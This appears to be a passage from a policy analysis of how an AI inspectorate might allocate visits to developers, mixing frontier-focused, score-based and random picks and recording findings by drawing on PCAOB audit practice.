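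The combined scheme's main advantage is that its results hardly depend on the score. Ten visits chosen by score prevent either 31 or 6 units of harm, depending on a quality that the inspectorate can't yet measure. The combined scheme prevents 31 or 32, because the six visits that need no score prevent 30 of those units.

### Which assumptions decide the result

The most important assumption is that harm at the frontier is 20 times as great as elsewhere. If a dangerous practice outside the frontier did more than about 7 units of harm instead of 5, ten visits chosen by the good score would prevent more harm than the combined scheme. With a score that caught half of dangerous firms, the threshold would be about 29 units. A regulator that expects small firms to copy frontier abilities cheaply should therefore move visits away from the frontier, if it has a score it can trust.

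The calculation also assumes that frontier developers are as likely to be careless as other developers. If they were much more careful, most of the six visits would be wasted.

The lottery's two visits prevent little harm in this calculation. If the inspectorate allocated them by the good score instead, it would prevent about 1.4 more units of harm a year. A sceptic could use the same kind of arithmetic to argue that all ten visits should go to frontier developers. If an inspection finds a fault 60 percent of the time, and a second visit is as likely as the first to catch what the first missed, a second visit to a frontier developer prevents 1.2 units on average, compared with 0.15 for a random visit elsewhere.

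The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it rests on guesses. Inspectors should still make some visits outside the frontier, because otherwise they will never find out whether the 5 units or the 5 percent were wrong. These visits also reach some developers before they join the frontier.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine American inspection and audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* and concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI, though they call the estimate rough. With that many staff, an inspectorate could visit all 40 developers every year and would only need to choose what to examine at each.

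### What inspectors would have to record

To improve the mix, the inspectorate needs to know whether inspectors find worse problems at firms chosen by score than at firms chosen by lottery. For each visit, it should record how it chose the firm, the firm's chance of selection, its score and indicators at the time, the hours spent, and everything the inspectors found. It should also record later incidents at firms it did not visit.

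Even with perfect records, the inspectorate would need to visit about 100 whole firms chosen by the good score and about 100 chosen by lottery to reliably tell the score's hit rate of 17 percent from the lottery's 5 percent. At two of each a year, that would take 50 years.

The PCAOB learns faster because it samples individual audits within firms. An AI inspectorate could likewise sample records of security alerts, safety tests and decisions to use a model in-house. Suppose it examined 20 such records a year at each of the six frontier developers, 15 chosen by risk and five at random. That would give it 30 random records a year instead of two random firms. If the developers had handled all 30 properly, the inspectorate could be 95 percent confident that they mishandled no more than about one in ten of all such records. It could also compare the risk-based picks with the random ones every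 year, as the PCAOB's figures allow, and adjust how many records it chose each way. This would work only if the developers kept complete logs.

Findings also depend on who does the inspecting. The share of audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest American audit firms fell from 20 percent in the 2024 inspections to 8 percent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability of a fall that large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the regulator, the PCAOB, may have become more lenient, because the SEC had replaced most of its board and cut its budget and staff. This remains a suspicion because the law keeps the inspection process confidential, and the firms may have improved. But a score trained on such results could not distinguish better audits from more lenient inspections.

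An AI inspectorate could guard against this by having a second team re-examine a few randomly chosen records each year without seeing the first team's conclusions. Audit firms can challenge a draft PCAOB report before publication, and outsiders never learn which findings the board removed. An AI inspectorate should keep its draft findings alongside the final ones, with a note of who changed them and why.
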